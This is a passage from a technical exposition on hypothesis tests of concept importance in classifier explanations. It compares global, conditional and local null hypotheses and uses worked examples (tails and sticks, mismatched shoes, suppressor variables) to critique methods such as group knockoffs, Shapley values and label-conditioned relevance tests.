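The conditioning set Z_-j is part of the hypothesis, so changing the list of concepts can change the verdict on those that stay on it. In the wildlife collection, "stripes" is important and "savanna" is not. If the user removes "stripes", "savanna" becomes important, because no remaining concept accounts for its association with the classifier's output. If the user instead adds "black-and-white coat", whose score is high for exactly the zebras, "stripes" becomes unimportant. Neither change affects the classifier or the photographs. A claim that a concept is conditionally important is therefore incomplete without the list.

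One response is to accept this because the user chooses the question. Teneggi and Sulam present the free choice of concepts as an advantage, since a physician, a patient, a developer and a regulator may each want an explanation in different terms. A regulator might ask whether skin tone adds anything to the twelve signs that dermatologists look for, while a developer might ask whether it adds anything to the photograph's brightness and contrast. Their answers can differ and both be correct, just as a regression coefficient can change when the analyst includes another variable.

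This defence works only if the list is chosen honestly and made public. A developer who wanted skin tone to appear unimportant could add "complexion" to the list. Even if the two scores differed, a test would need many more images to detect what skin tone adds. An audit is more convincing if someone other than the developer fixes the list before testing and publishes it with the results.

Deleting all the concepts that turn out to be unimportant at once is safe only if the separate null hypotheses together imply the joint one. According to *High-dimensional Statistical Inference and Variable Selection Using Sufficient Dimension Association* (2024), they do if all the variables have a positive and continuous joint density. Duplicate concepts violate this condition, and deleting both would discard all the information the list contained about the output.

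Deleting concepts one at a time, and testing again after each deletion, avoids the problem. Boege lists a rule called Contraction, which holds for every distribution. If B adds no information about the output to A and the rest of the list, and A adds none to the rest after we delete B, then A and B together add none to the rest. If A and B are duplicates, testing A after deleting B would show that A is important. The order of deletion decides which duplicate remains, but the shortened list loses no information about the output if each verdict is correct. A failure to reject does not guarantee that a verdict is correct.

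### Testing groups of concepts

Another remedy is to test related concepts together. For a group G, the null hypothesis is that the output is independent of all the scores in G given the scores outside it:

Ŷ ⊥ Z_G | Z_-G

If A and B are duplicates and the output is A, the group {A, B} is important whether the two scores agree in 99 or 100 per cent of images. Groups also help with the saturated list in two dimensions. Suppose Ŷ = Z₁ and the embedding varies freely in both directions. The pairs {Z₁, Z₂} and {Z₁, Z₃} are both important, because the remaining score does not determine the output. The pair {Z₂, Z₃} is not important, because the remaining score, Z₁, is the output. Only the pairs that include the first concept are important, so the analyst can identify it as the one that matters.

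Longer lists may need large groups. Suppose a list has 600 concept vectors in 512 dimensions, and any 512 of the vectors are linearly independent. The concepts outside a group then determine the embedding unless the group contains at least 89 concepts. Grouping works well for a list with a few synonyms, but a badly saturated list needs to be shortened.

Dai and Barber developed a method for testing groups in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (2016). They expected it to help most when correlations are high within groups and low between them. Gu and He measured the benefit and its drawback in *A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs* (2024). They took the real genotypes of 5,000 people at 1,000 positions, simulated a trait that depended on ten of the positions, and repeated this 500 times. The standard method, which tests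 one position at a time, found about 60 per cent of the important positions at a setting meant to keep false discoveries to 20 per cent of all discoveries on average. Testing groups of correlated positions found about 80 per cent of the important groups at a stricter setting of 10 per cent.

The grouped results were less detailed. The groups reported as important contained more than six positions on average, although in most of the truly important groups only one position affected the trait. Similarly, if a test shows that the group "meat", "meat teeth", "hunter" and "stalker" is important for "tiger", the user learns that at least one of the four adds something to the rest of the list, but not which one.

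Gu and He propose a compromise that tests each variable separately but conditions only on the other groups, so a concept's near-synonyms in its own group are not held fixed. If Ŷ = A and B duplicates A, both count as important. Their method kept most of the power of group testing and was more precise about which variables mattered. However, a concept can count as important merely because it is correlated with another member of its group. If B agrees with A in only 99 per cent of images, B still counts as important, although it gives no further information about Ŷ once A is known.

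Both approaches require the user to decide which concepts belong together, although a hierarchical procedure can start with large clusters and split them as far as the data allow. The result then depends on the grouping as well as the list of concepts. *Panning for Gold* makes a related point about genetic studies. When researchers defend the discovery of a variant that has no effect itself because it lies close to one that does, they are making a claim about a region of the genome and should count their errors by region. Similarly, a user who cares about predation in general, and not about the word "hunter", should test the group of concepts as a unit.

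## Why neither kind of importance implies the other

In the wildlife collection, "savanna" was globally important but not conditionally important. The reverse can also happen, so a test of one hypothesis cannot replace a test of the other. The table gives a concept for each of the four combinations.

| | Conditionally important | Conditionally unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| **Globally important** | "Tail", for a model that outputs "dog" exactly when there is a tail | "Stick", for the same model |
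| **Globally unimportant** | "Red left shoe", for a model that detects mismatched pairs of shoes | "Watermark", for the dog model, if watermarks appear at random |

### Tails, sticks and shoes

A few numbers make Teneggi and Sulam's example of a dog classifier precise. Suppose half of all photographs show a tail. A stick appears in 80 per cent of photographs with a tail and 20 per cent of those without. The model outputs "dog" exactly when there is a tail.

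| Tail | Stick | Output | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Dog | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Dog | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Not dog | 0.1 |
| No | No | Not dog | 0.4 |

The output is "dog" for 80 per cent of the photographs with a stick and 20 per cent of those without, so "stick" is globally important. But the output is "dog" for every photograph with a tail and for none without one, whether or not there is a stick, so "stick" is conditionally unimportant. "Tail" is important in both senses, because it determines the output even among photographs that all contain a stick.

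A concept can also have neither kind of importance. Suppose software adds a watermark to a random half of the photographs and the model ignores it. The watermark is independent of the tail, the stick and the output, so knowing about it doesn't help predict the output, even if we also know the other concepts.

Rane and colleagues used real images to create a situation similar to that of the stick. They trained a skin-cancer classifier to rely on the synthetic microscope lens, using images without the timestamp. They then audited it on images in which the timestamp tended to appear with the lens. A linear probe assigned the timestamp more importance as its correlation with the lens increased. Their own method, which accounts for the other concepts, assigned the timestamp an importance of less than 1 per cent.

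A concept can be conditionally important without being globally important. Suppose a model outputs 1 when the two shoes in a photograph have different colours and 0 otherwise. Each shoe is red or blue with equal probability, independently of the other. The output is then the exclusive-or of the concepts "red left shoe" and "red right shoe". Half of the photographs with a red left shoe show a mismatched pair, as do half of those with a blue left shoe, so the output is independent of the left shoe's colour. Once we know that the right shoe is red, however, the left shoe's colour determines the output. The same holds with left and right exchanged, so both concepts are globally unimportant but conditionally important.

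A concept in the "neither" cell can still help determine the model's output. If the list contained an exact duplicate of each shoe concept, all four concepts would be unimportant in both senses, even though together they determine the output.

### Weights that cancel

A linear classifier can also produce this pattern. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier uses two scores: how dark the lesion looks, Z₁, and how dim the lighting is, Z₂. The scores are jointly normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.6, because lesions look darker in dim light. The output is Ŷ = Z₁ − 0.6Z₂, so

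Cov(Ŷ, Z₂) = Cov(Z₁, Z₂) − 0.6 Var(Z₂) = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

The best prediction of a lesion's apparent darkness, Z₁, from dim lighting, Z₂, is 0.6Z₂, and the classifier subtracts exactly that amount from Z₁. Its output therefore has zero covariance with Z₂. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so "dim lighting" is globally unimportant. It is still conditionally important, because if two lesions look equally dark, the one in dimmer light gets a lower output.

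More generally, if Ŷ = Z₁ + bZ₂, the covariance between the output and the lighting, Z₂, is 0.6 + b. When b = 0, the classifier does not use the lighting, so the lighting is globally important but conditionally unimportant. When b = −0.6, the covariance is zero, and the lighting is conditionally important but globally unimportant. For any other value of b, the lighting is important in both senses.

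Training can produce this cancellation without anyone intending it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) studies a task with two features. One contains the signal plus noise, and the other contains only noise, which is correlated with the noise in the first. The paper derives the classifier with the lowest possible error. This classifier's weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.6 if the two noise terms have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6. The second feature helps the classifier remove noise from the first, but its covariance with the output is zero. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

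Researchers disagree about whether a suppressor is important. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to be associated with the target, so they consider it a mistake when an explanation method highlights a suppressor. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) instead requires a feature's importance to be zero exactly when the feature is independent of the target given the other features, so a suppressor counts as important.

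The better standard depends on the purpose. A dermatologist looking for signs of melanoma learns nothing from the lighting alone, but an auditor needs to know that the classifier uses lighting, because the cancellation may not hold in another population. If a clinic bought cameras that partly corrected for dim light, and the correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the covariance between the output and Z₂ would become −0.4, and patients photographed in dim light would tend to get lower melanoma scores.

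### Three dependence graphs

Small graphs help explain when the two kinds of importance come apart. An arrow from A to B means that A helps determine B.

| Graph | A and C when B is unknown | A and C when B is known |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C | Usually dependent | Independent |
| Common cause: A ← B → C | Usually dependent | Independent |
| Common effect: A → B ← C | Independent | Usually dependent |

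Chains and common causes produce concepts that are globally but not conditionally important. Teneggi and Sulam built a chain into a set of synthetic images of coloured digits. The number of blue zeros influences the number of green fives, which influences the number of red threes. Under the probabilities they chose, an image has three red threes, rather than two, with probability 0.20 if it has no blue zeros and 0.53 if it has two. Given the number of green fives, however, the number of red threes does not depend on the number of blue zeros. The output of a model that counts red threes correctly will therefore depend on the blue zeros globally but not conditionally.

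In the dog photograph example, the presence of a dog makes both a tail and a stick more likely, and the tail determines the output. The stick is therefore associated with the output, but once we know whether there is a tail, knowing whether there is a stick doesn't help us predict the output.

A common effect can make a concept conditionally important even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a model outputs 1 exactly when a garden sprinkler is on. The sprinkler is on in half of the photographs, it is raining in half, and the two are independent. The grass is wet if the sprinkler is on or it is raining. The user's list contains "rain" and "wet grass" but not "sprinkler".

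Knowing only whether it is raining doesn't help predict the output. But if the grass is wet and it isn't raining, the sprinkler must be on, so the output is always 1, whereas if the grass is wet and it is raining, the output is 1 only half of the time. "Rain" is therefore conditionally important, though it would not be if the user added "sprinkler" to the list. Here the global independence would hold even if rain were rarer or sprinklers more common, because it doesn't depend on a balance of probabilities.

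The shoe example does rely on such a balance. An arrow runs from each shoe directly to the output, so we would normally expect the output to depend on each shoe alone. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data often rule out such coincidences by assuming what is called faithfulness. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) examines sets of three variables that violate this assumption because every pair is independent but the three together are not. Each pair then becomes dependent given the third, so we cannot tell from the data alone which variable is the effect of the other two. In an audit, we know that the output is the effect because the model computes it from the image.

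If faithfulness held, the output would depend globally on every concept with an arrow into it. Exact violations are rare unless training produces them, but near-violations cause almost as much trouble because they make global dependence hard to detect. Suppose 51 per cent of right shoes were red instead of 50. The output would then be 1 for 49 per cent of photographs with a red left shoe and 51 per cent of those with a blue one, so "red left shoe" would be globally important. But a test at level 0.05 would need about 20,000 photographs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, while a few dozen would be enough to detect the conditional dependence.

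### Is conditional independence "a stronger condition"?

Conditional independence does not imply marginal independence, which is independence with nothing held fixed. In the stick example, the output is independent of "stick" given "tail", but not independent of it overall. This contradicts Teneggi and Sulam's description of conditional independence as "a stronger condition than marginal independence", since a stronger condition implies the weaker one. They gave that description to explain why their tests on photographs of animals rejected the conditional null hypothesis less often than the global one.

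Raskutti and colleagues prove that if a feature is independent of all the other features, conditional independence from the outcome does imply marginal independence. This is because the output's distribution depends only on the other scores under the conditional null hypothesis, and those scores have the same distribution whatever the value of Z_j. Even then, marginal independence does not imply conditional independence, as in the shoes example. The independence assumption is also unlikely to hold for the scores of concepts such as "hunter" and "stalker".

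If every globally important concept were also conditionally important, the conditional null hypothesis would be false for at least as many concepts as the global one. Tests with equal power would then reject the conditional null hypothesis at least as often, so this implication would not explain the conditional test's lower rejection rate.

Conditional importance is not, in general, a stricter condition than global importance, since "red left shoe" is conditionally important without being globally important. Perhaps Teneggi and Sulam meant that conditional *dependence* is stricter, which would predict fewer rejections.

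A concept can be globally important without being conditionally important when it is redundant with other concepts. For example, near-synonyms can each be globally important while adding little or no information about the classifier's output beyond what the other concepts in the list provide.

The other explanation is low power. A concept may add something to the rest of the list, but too little for the test to detect. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) measured this loss of power in a simulation with a network that reads DNA sequences, where each unit detected one short pattern. In one version, some of the informative patterns came in pairs whose occurrences had a correlation of 0.9. Every unit that detected a paired pattern carried information that the rest of the layer lacked, so its conditional null hypothesis was false.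 Even so, tests of single units found them reliably only with at least 2,000 sequences. A procedure that could also test clusters of units found a cluster within almost every pair at every sample size, starting from 200 sequences.

An auditor can try to separate the two explanations by testing more images. The rejection rate should eventually rise if the concept adds a little and the test can detect that form of dependence, but it should stay low if the concept adds nothing.

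### Why global tests make a poor filter

If the simpler global test is used to shorten a long list of concepts before the conditional test is run, it will discard both shoe concepts and the lighting, all of which the models use.

Statisticians met the same problem when choosing among thousands of variables. In *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, Fan and Lv (2008) proposed keeping only the variables most strongly correlated with the outcome, but warned that this method misses a variable that matters jointly with others but has no correlation with the outcome by itself. In one of their simulations, three variables had a weight of 5 and a fourth had a weight of about −10.6. The fourth had the largest weight in absolute value, but the correlations between the variables made it uncorrelated with the outcome. With 1,000 candidate variables and samples of 20,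 50 or 70 observations, screening did not keep all four variables in any of the 200 data sets simulated at each sample size.

More data does not necessarily stop screening by correlation from dropping a variable that matters. In *A note on marginal correlation based screening*, Dutta and Roy (2017) gave an example in which the outcome depends on x₁ and x₃, with weights of −0.8 and 12.8, but not on x₂. The correlation is 0.25 between neighbouring variables and 0.0625 between x₁ and x₃. The covariance of x₁ with the outcome is therefore −0.8 + 0.0625 × 12.8 = 0, while that of x₂ is 0.25 × (−0.8 + 12.8) = 3. Screening by correlation favours x₂ over x₁, even though the outcome depends on x₁ and not on x₂ once the other variables are known. When they used screening to keep half of the variables, they lost x₁ in 56 per cent of runs with 50 observations and 62 per cent with 1,000.

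A filter that ranks variables instead of testing them can miss important ones even without exact cancellation. In Dutta and Roy's other example, four important variables each have a covariance of 1 with the outcome, but every unimportant variable has a covariance of 4. With 1,000 observations and 2,000 variables, screening lost each of the four in at least 96 per cent of runs. With enough data, a global test would reject the null hypothesis for these four variables, but also for all the unimportant ones.

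Fan and Lv's remedy is to screen repeatedly. After choosing some variables, they subtract the part of the outcome that those variables predict and screen the remaining variables against what is left. In their simulation, this recovered all four important variables every time. It would also work for the skin-lesion classifier. The lesion's darkness has a correlation of 0.8 with the output, so it passes the first round. Once we subtract the part of the output that darkness predicts, the remainder has a correlation of −0.8 with the lighting. But repeated screening cannot find the shoes, because neither shoe is associated with the output and so there is nothing to choose in the first round.

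With a list of about twenty concepts, an auditor can avoid the problem by running both tests on every concept. If a longer list requires screening, the auditor can still hold the discarded concepts' scores fixed when testing the rest, which keeps the conditional hypotheses the same. The auditor should then report the discarded concepts as "not tested for conditional importance" rather than as unimportant.

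## Local conditional importance: does the concept matter for this input?

The two global hypotheses describe a population, but people often want an explanation of one prediction. A patient whose photograph gets a high melanoma score may want to know whether the colour of this particular lesion mattered. The third definition that Teneggi and Sulam propose concerns a single input with concept scores z. The analyst chooses a concept j and a set S of other concepts, and then takes three steps:

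1. Draw embeddings at random from those in the population that share the input's scores on every concept in S, and run the classifier on them. Call the resulting random output Ŷ_S.
2. Draw embeddings that share those scores and also share the input's score for concept j. Call this output Ŷ_S,j.
3. Compare the two distributions.

The null hypothesis is that the distributions are the same:

P(Ŷ_S,j) = P(Ŷ_S)

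If it is false, concept j has local conditional importance for this input, given S.

Suppose we run the husky classifier mentioned earlier, which responds to snow only when the dog's face is hidden, on a collection of husky photographs. The face is visible in half of them, and half contain snow, independently of whether the face is visible. The output for "husky" is 0.9 whenever the face is visible. When the face is hidden, the output is 0.8 with snow and 0.2 without. We can test "snow" for two photographs that contain it.

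| Photograph | S | Outputs given S | Outputs given S and snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face hidden | Face | 0.8 or 0.2, equally often | Always 0.8 |
| Face visible | Face | Always 0.9 | Always 0.9 |
| Either | Empty | 0.9 (half), 0.8 (quarter), 0.2 (quarter) | 0.9 (half), 0.8 (half) |

Given the face, "snow" is important for the first photograph but not for the second. If S is empty, "snow" is important for both. The snow score is then the only score to compare, so the result is the same for every photograph with that score.

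Teneggi and Sulam's coloured digits have the same structure. An image contains three red threes with probability 0.9 if the number of orange threes multiplied by the number of green fives is at least 3, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Suppose a model counts the red threes correctly. In an image without orange threes, the product is zero however many green fives there are, so the green fives are unimportant given the orange threes. In an image with one orange three and three green fives, they are important. The probability of three red threes is about 0.37 given only that there is one orange three, and 0.9 given that there are also three green fives.

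In Teneggi and Sulam's definition of local importance, the embeddings need to match the input only on the chosen scores, so they may come from very different images. Raskutti and colleagues use "local" to mean nearby: a feature is locally irrelevant if the function stays the same when that feature varies in a small neighbourhood of the input. Teneggi and Sulam's definition doesn't use the model's output for the input itself, so two photographs with the same scores get the same result even if their outputs are 0.9 and 0.1.

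Whether "snow" is important also depends on the population. If every husky with a hidden face in the collection stood in snow, the outputs in the first row would always be 0.8, and "snow" would be unimportant for the same photograph and model.

### Earlier tests on pixels and words

Researchers first tested importance for a single prediction on parts of the input, such as words or patches of pixels. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) replaced a part with plausible alternatives drawn to fit the rest of the input. If the original output is higher than almost all the outputs after replacement, the part is important. With K replacements, the p-value is (1 + m) / (K + 1), where m is the number of replacements whose output is at least as high as the original.

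Burns and colleagues explain that they did not test whether the output is independent of a feature given all the others because that null hypothesis would always be false. A neural network's output is a deterministic function of its input, and changing any feature usually changes the output at least slightly. A short list of concepts avoids this problem because it leaves most of the embedding undetermined. The output still varies when we know all the concept scores, and its distribution may be the same whether or not we condition on one particular score.

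The reliability of such a test depends on the quality of the replacements. In one photograph, the classifier gave "airship" a probability of 0.970. Replacing the airship lowered this to 0.052. Replacing a patch of empty sky lowered it to 0.811, but only because the infilling software produced an unrealistic image. Burns and colleagues' faster test, which draws a single replacement, selected both patches as important.

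The explanation randomization test in *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) lets the analyst choose which of the input's features to hold fixed. It samples the rest from their conditional distribution and checks whether also fixing feature j changes the distribution of the output. For example, a clinician could test whether a model's prediction for one patient depends on age when the patient's blood pressure and weight are known. If every feature except j is already fixed, adding j completes the input and the output becomes a single number, f(x). The test then reduces to that of Burns and colleagues.

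The definition for concepts applies the same comparison to concept scores. The analyst needs to draw only embeddings, not whole images, because the classifier acts on the embedding. Even when S and j together include every concept on the list, many embeddings share the same scores, so the scores do not determine a single output.

### How the three hypotheses fit together

The outputs of embeddings that share the scores in S have the distribution P(Ŷ | Z_S = z_S). The local null hypothesis is therefore

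P(Ŷ | Z_S = z_S, Z_j = z_j) = P(Ŷ | Z_S = z_S)

This equation applies the definition of conditional independence, Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | Z_S, at a single point z. Conditional independence holds over the population exactly when the equation holds for almost every z, meaning all inputs except perhaps a set with probability zero. The two global hypotheses are the extreme cases of this conditional independence.

| Set S | Local null true for almost every input |
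|---|---|
| Empty | Ŷ ⊥ Z_j (global null) |
| Some other concepts | Ŷ ⊥ Z_j given Z_S |
| All other concepts | Ŷ ⊥ Z_j given Z_-j (global conditional null) |

For a fixed S, a concept that matters locally on a set of inputs with positive probability also matters over the population. In the husky collection, the face is hidden in half of the photographs, and "snow" matters given the face in those photographs, so "snow" has global conditional importance. Conversely, if a population hypothesis is false, the concept matters locally for a nonzero, though perhaps small, share of inputs.

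The implication can fail if S changes. For example, "red left shoe" is globally unimportant even though it matters for every photograph when S contains the right shoe. "Stick" matters for every photograph when S is empty, but it is conditionally unimportant.

If the population hypothesis is true, an image drawn at random from the population satisfies the local null with probability 1. So an auditor who draws an image at random and finds a concept that truly matters for it can conclude that the concept matters over the population, for the same S. The image must be drawn at random because, when scores are continuous, any particular combination of scores has probability zero, and a single exception would not make the population hypothesis false. The conclusion also doesn't follow for an image from outside the population.

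Burk and colleagues describe a similar range of choices for input features. Relative feature importance replaces a feature's value with one drawn conditional on a chosen set of other features. This gives conditional feature importance when the set contains all the other features, and permutation importance when it is empty. The example from Ewald and colleagues showed that permutation importance does not measure plain independence.

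### "Fishing" and the English springer

Teneggi and Sulam write that a concept may be locally important even if it is not globally important. Their example is "fishing" for the class "English springer", a breed of gundog. They say the concept may not be globally important, but their test found it important for a photograph of a dog in water. If both statements referred to the same S and population, a random image would show this pattern with probability zero.

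However, the global half of the comparison comes from the weights of a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, not from a test of either global hypothesis. "Fishing" had one of the four lowest weights, but that weight need not be zero. The weights also describe the linear substitute rather than the original classifier, and the substitute uses all the concepts at once, whereas each local test held only one other concept fixed.

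The effect may be rare. Suppose "fishing" affects the output only in photographs of dogs in water, which make up 1 per cent of the total. Both the local and the population hypotheses would be false for the same S, but a sample of 400 photographs would contain about four such dogs. A linear model could easily give "fishing" a weight near zero, while a local test that starts from one of these photographs could detect the effect.

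The local test could also reject for a less obvious reason, even if the water had no effect on the output for this dog. The photographs come from Imagenette, whose ten classes include the tench, a freshwater fish. Photographs of tench often show an angler holding the fish. The embeddings with a fishing score like that of the dog in water may therefore include many from tench photographs, for which the output for "English springer" is low.

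The example is still a good reason not to dismiss a concept for its low weight in a linear model, but it does not show that a concept can be locally important without being globally important when S is the same.

### Choosing the set S

With m concepts on the list, each concept has 2^(m−1) possible sets S. Teneggi and Sulam tested 14 concepts per image, which gives 8,192 null hypotheses for each concept. A list of 20 would give 524,288.

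Sometimes the purpose determines S. A clinician who already has a patient's blood pressure and weight can hold those fixed and test age. Without such a reason, an analyst might try many sets and report any rejection, which produces false positives. If 13 null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one rejection at level 0.05 is 49 per cent. Dividing the level by 8,192 would correct for testing every set. But the smallest p-value the explanation randomization test can produce with K random draws is 1/(K + 1), so each test would need at least 163,839 draws to reject.

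Teneggi and Sulam instead fix the size of S at 1, 2 or 4, choose sets of that size at random, and average the results of 100 tests. With 13 other concepts, there are 13 sets of size 1 and 715 of size 4. A hundred tests use each set of size 1 about eight times, but cover at most 14 per cent of the sets of size 4.

The rejection rate estimates how likely the test is to reject for a randomly chosen set of that size. If the concept is unimportant given every such set, the true rate is at most α. An observed rate well above α is therefore evidence that the concept matters given at least one of them. Teneggi and Sulam, in their experiment on bird photographs, counted a concept as important when its rate exceeded α = 0.05, which leaves no margin for chance. If all 100 null hypotheses were true and each independent test rejected with probability exactly 0.05, there would be a 38 per cent chance of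 more than five rejections, enough to count the concept as important. That chance would be lower with a more conservative test.

The average does not show which sets were responsible. Suppose the tests make no errors and the list for the dog classifier contains "tail", "stick" and 12 unrelated concepts. With sets of size 1, "stick" matters given each of the unrelated concepts but not given "tail", so its rejection rate is 12/13, or 92 per cent. Suppose also that the list for the shoe classifier contains the two shoes and 12 unrelated concepts. "Red left shoe" matters only given the right shoe, so its rate is 1/13, or 8 per cent. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on a concept, because the dog classifier does not use the stick, while the shoe classifier depends on the left shoe for every prediction.

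Teneggi and Sulam expect adding a concept to have a smaller effect when S is larger, which is plausible when concepts overlap but isn't true in general. For the husky with a hidden face, for example, adding "snow" raises the average output by 0.15 when S is empty and by 0.30 when S contains the face.

Shapley values, a popular measure of importance from game theory, average over sets of every size. For concept scores, the Shapley value of concept j for one input would be

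φ_j = Σ_S w_S (E[Ŷ_S,j] − E[Ŷ_S])

The weights w_S give each size of S the same total weight and divide it equally among the sets of that size. For "snow", the value is (0.15 + 0.30)/2 = 0.225 when the face is hidden. When the face is visible, the value is (0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.075, although the classifier does not use snow in such photographs.

Each term in the sum is the difference in means for one local null hypothesis. If every null is true, the Shapley value is zero. The converse is false because two distributions can differ while having the same mean, and because positive and negative terms can cancel.

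Teneggi and colleagues asked what a large Shapley value implies statistically. They combined the tests for all subsets of input features into one test, whose null hypothesis is that feature j has no effect given any subset. Twice the weighted average of the separate p-values is a valid p-value for this hypothesis. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and each one-sided test compares single draws, the expected value of this combined p-value is at most about 2(1 − φ_j), where φ_j is the feature's Shapley value. The bound therefore guarantees an expected p-value of 0.05 or less only if φ_j is at least 0.975. In the paper's hypothetical medical example, age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. The bound is above 1 for all four, so it doesn't limit their p-values.

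An analyst could instead report results for different sets S separately. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) does this for input features, distinguishing what a feature can do alone from what it does in combination with the rest. For concepts, the analyst could report one result with S empty and another with S containing all the other concepts. "Stick" would be important only when S is empty, and "red left shoe" only when S contains all the other concepts.

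### Editing the concept out of the image

A local test compares groups of existing images. It may give a different result from comparing a photograph with a version that has the concept edited out.

In a photograph of a dog with a tail and a stick, "stick" is locally important when S is empty, but if we erased the stick, the output would still be "dog". Conversely, if "stripes" and "striped" always have the same score, "stripes" is locally unimportant given "striped", even though painting over a zebra's stripes could change the output.

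Researchers have debated the same distinction for Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes when we observe a feature's value, while the interventional version measures how it would change if we set the feature to another value. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives an example in which the function returns X₁ and never uses X₂. If the two features are correlated, X₂ has a non-zero conditional Shapley value but an interventional value of zero.

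According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because intervening on correlated features can create combinations that never occur in the data. Teneggi and Sulam's local definition is conditional, so it avoids such combinations but can count a concept that the classifier does not use.

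Recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for computing Shapley values, use the interventional version by default, as *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes. TreeSHAP's results may therefore disagree with those of a local test even though both are correct.

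## Other choices of what to hold fixed

Researchers have held things other than concept scores fixed. Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), compare only images with the same true label. CUTTIE, introduced in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, holds the rest of a network layer fixed and replaces the model's output with the true response. These choices change the hypothesis being tested, so a concept can be important under one and unimportant under another.

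| Null hypothesis | Question | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ŷ ⊥ Z_j given Z_-j | Does the concept tell us more about the output than the other listed concepts do? | Teneggi and Sulam |
| Ŷ ⊥ Z_j given Y | Does the output vary with the feature among inputs with the same true label? | Reimers and colleagues |
| Y ⊥ S_C given S_-C | Do the units in cluster C tell us more about the true response than the rest of the layer does? | CUTTIE |
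| Y ⊥ Z_j given Z_-j | Does the concept help predict the true label once we know the others? | Concept bottleneck models, through their weights |
| Ŷ ⊥ A | Does the output vary with a protected attribute A, such as sex? | Fairness research ("independence") |
| Ŷ ⊥ A given Y | Does it vary with A among people with the same true label? | Fairness research ("separation") |

### Holding the true label fixed

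In the wildlife collection, the output is associated with "savanna" only because zebras live there. Reimers and colleagues want to remove such associations without having to list the other concepts. They call a feature relevant if this null hypothesis is false:

Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | Y

The feature can be any number computed from the image or recorded with it, such as the area of an object or the age of a patient. The test needs only the features, labels and outputs, so an auditor can apply it without seeing the model's weights.

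When the test rejects the null hypothesis, Reimers and colleagues conclude that the feature causes the output. They rely on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both.

1. The feature and the output are dependent among inputs with the same label.
2. By Reichenbach's principle, the feature causes the output, the output causes the feature, or something else causes both.
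3. The output cannot cause the feature, because the model computes the output from an image that already exists.
4. The only possible common cause is the true label. It influences the features of the image and, through the training set, the model's weights. Holding the label fixed blocks this influence.
5. The feature therefore causes the output.

They tested the method on a small network that they could inspect. It had to distinguish images of a box from images of a cross, with a little random noise in every pixel. The network had a single filter of six pixels, so it could detect only one pattern. Seven such patterns appear in every box and in no cross, and each explained more than 97 per cent of the variance in the output. Given the label, only the pattern in the network's filter was still associated with the output. The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

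This result depended on the noise, because the network classified every test image correctly and without noise would have given all boxes the same output. An output that is constant within each class is independent of every feature given the label. For example, even "stripes" is irrelevant given the label in the wildlife collection. The test can detect a feature only if the output varies among images of the same class, so it works better on continuous scores than on final decisions.

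### Where the argument can fail

Step 4 assumes that the features of an image are unrelated once we know its class, but in real photographs they often are related. Suppose a model outputs 1 exactly when a tail is visible, and consider only photographs labelled "dog", half of them taken outdoors. A tail is visible in 90 per cent of the outdoor photographs and 30 per cent of the indoor ones. A stick appears in 50 per cent of the outdoor photographs and 10 per cent of the indoor ones, independently of the tail in each setting. The output is 1 for 80 per cent of the dogs with a stick but only 51 per cent of those without. The test would mark "stick" as relevant, although the model ignores sticks. Teneggi and Sulam's conditional test would give the right answer if "tail" were on the list.

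In his thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning*, Reimers (2023) argues that there can be no hidden common cause because the label completely determines the distribution of the images and the rest is random. However, drawing images at random does not make the features within an image independent. Reimers acknowledges a version of this problem. If a classifier uses an object's volume, the test will also report its height, because taller objects tend to have larger volumes. He suggests testing only the part of the height that the volume doesn't predict, but the user must already suspect volume to do this. He expects few such false positives in high-dimensional data, where many features are unrelated.

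Step 2 can fail even without a common cause. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, give the example of a car that starts only if its battery is charged and its starter works. Suppose each part fails independently in 10 per cent of cars, and a mechanic sees only cars that failed to start. Among these, a car with a charged battery always has a broken starter, whereas one with a flat battery has a broken starter only 10 per cent of the time. Selecting the cars this way makes the two faults dependent. Similarly, if doctors photograph harmless moles only when the moles are large or irregular, size and irregularity will be dependent among the harmless moles in the image archive, and a classifier that responds only to size will seem to use irregularity.

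The argument also assumes that the label influences the features. This makes sense for a disease that changes how skin looks, but not for labels that people assign based on what they see. Suppose ice and fog occur independently, annotators label a road "unsafe" if there is either, and a model detects only ice. Holding the label fixed then makes the model's output depend on fog, just as holding "wet grass" fixed created a dependence between rain and the sprinkler.

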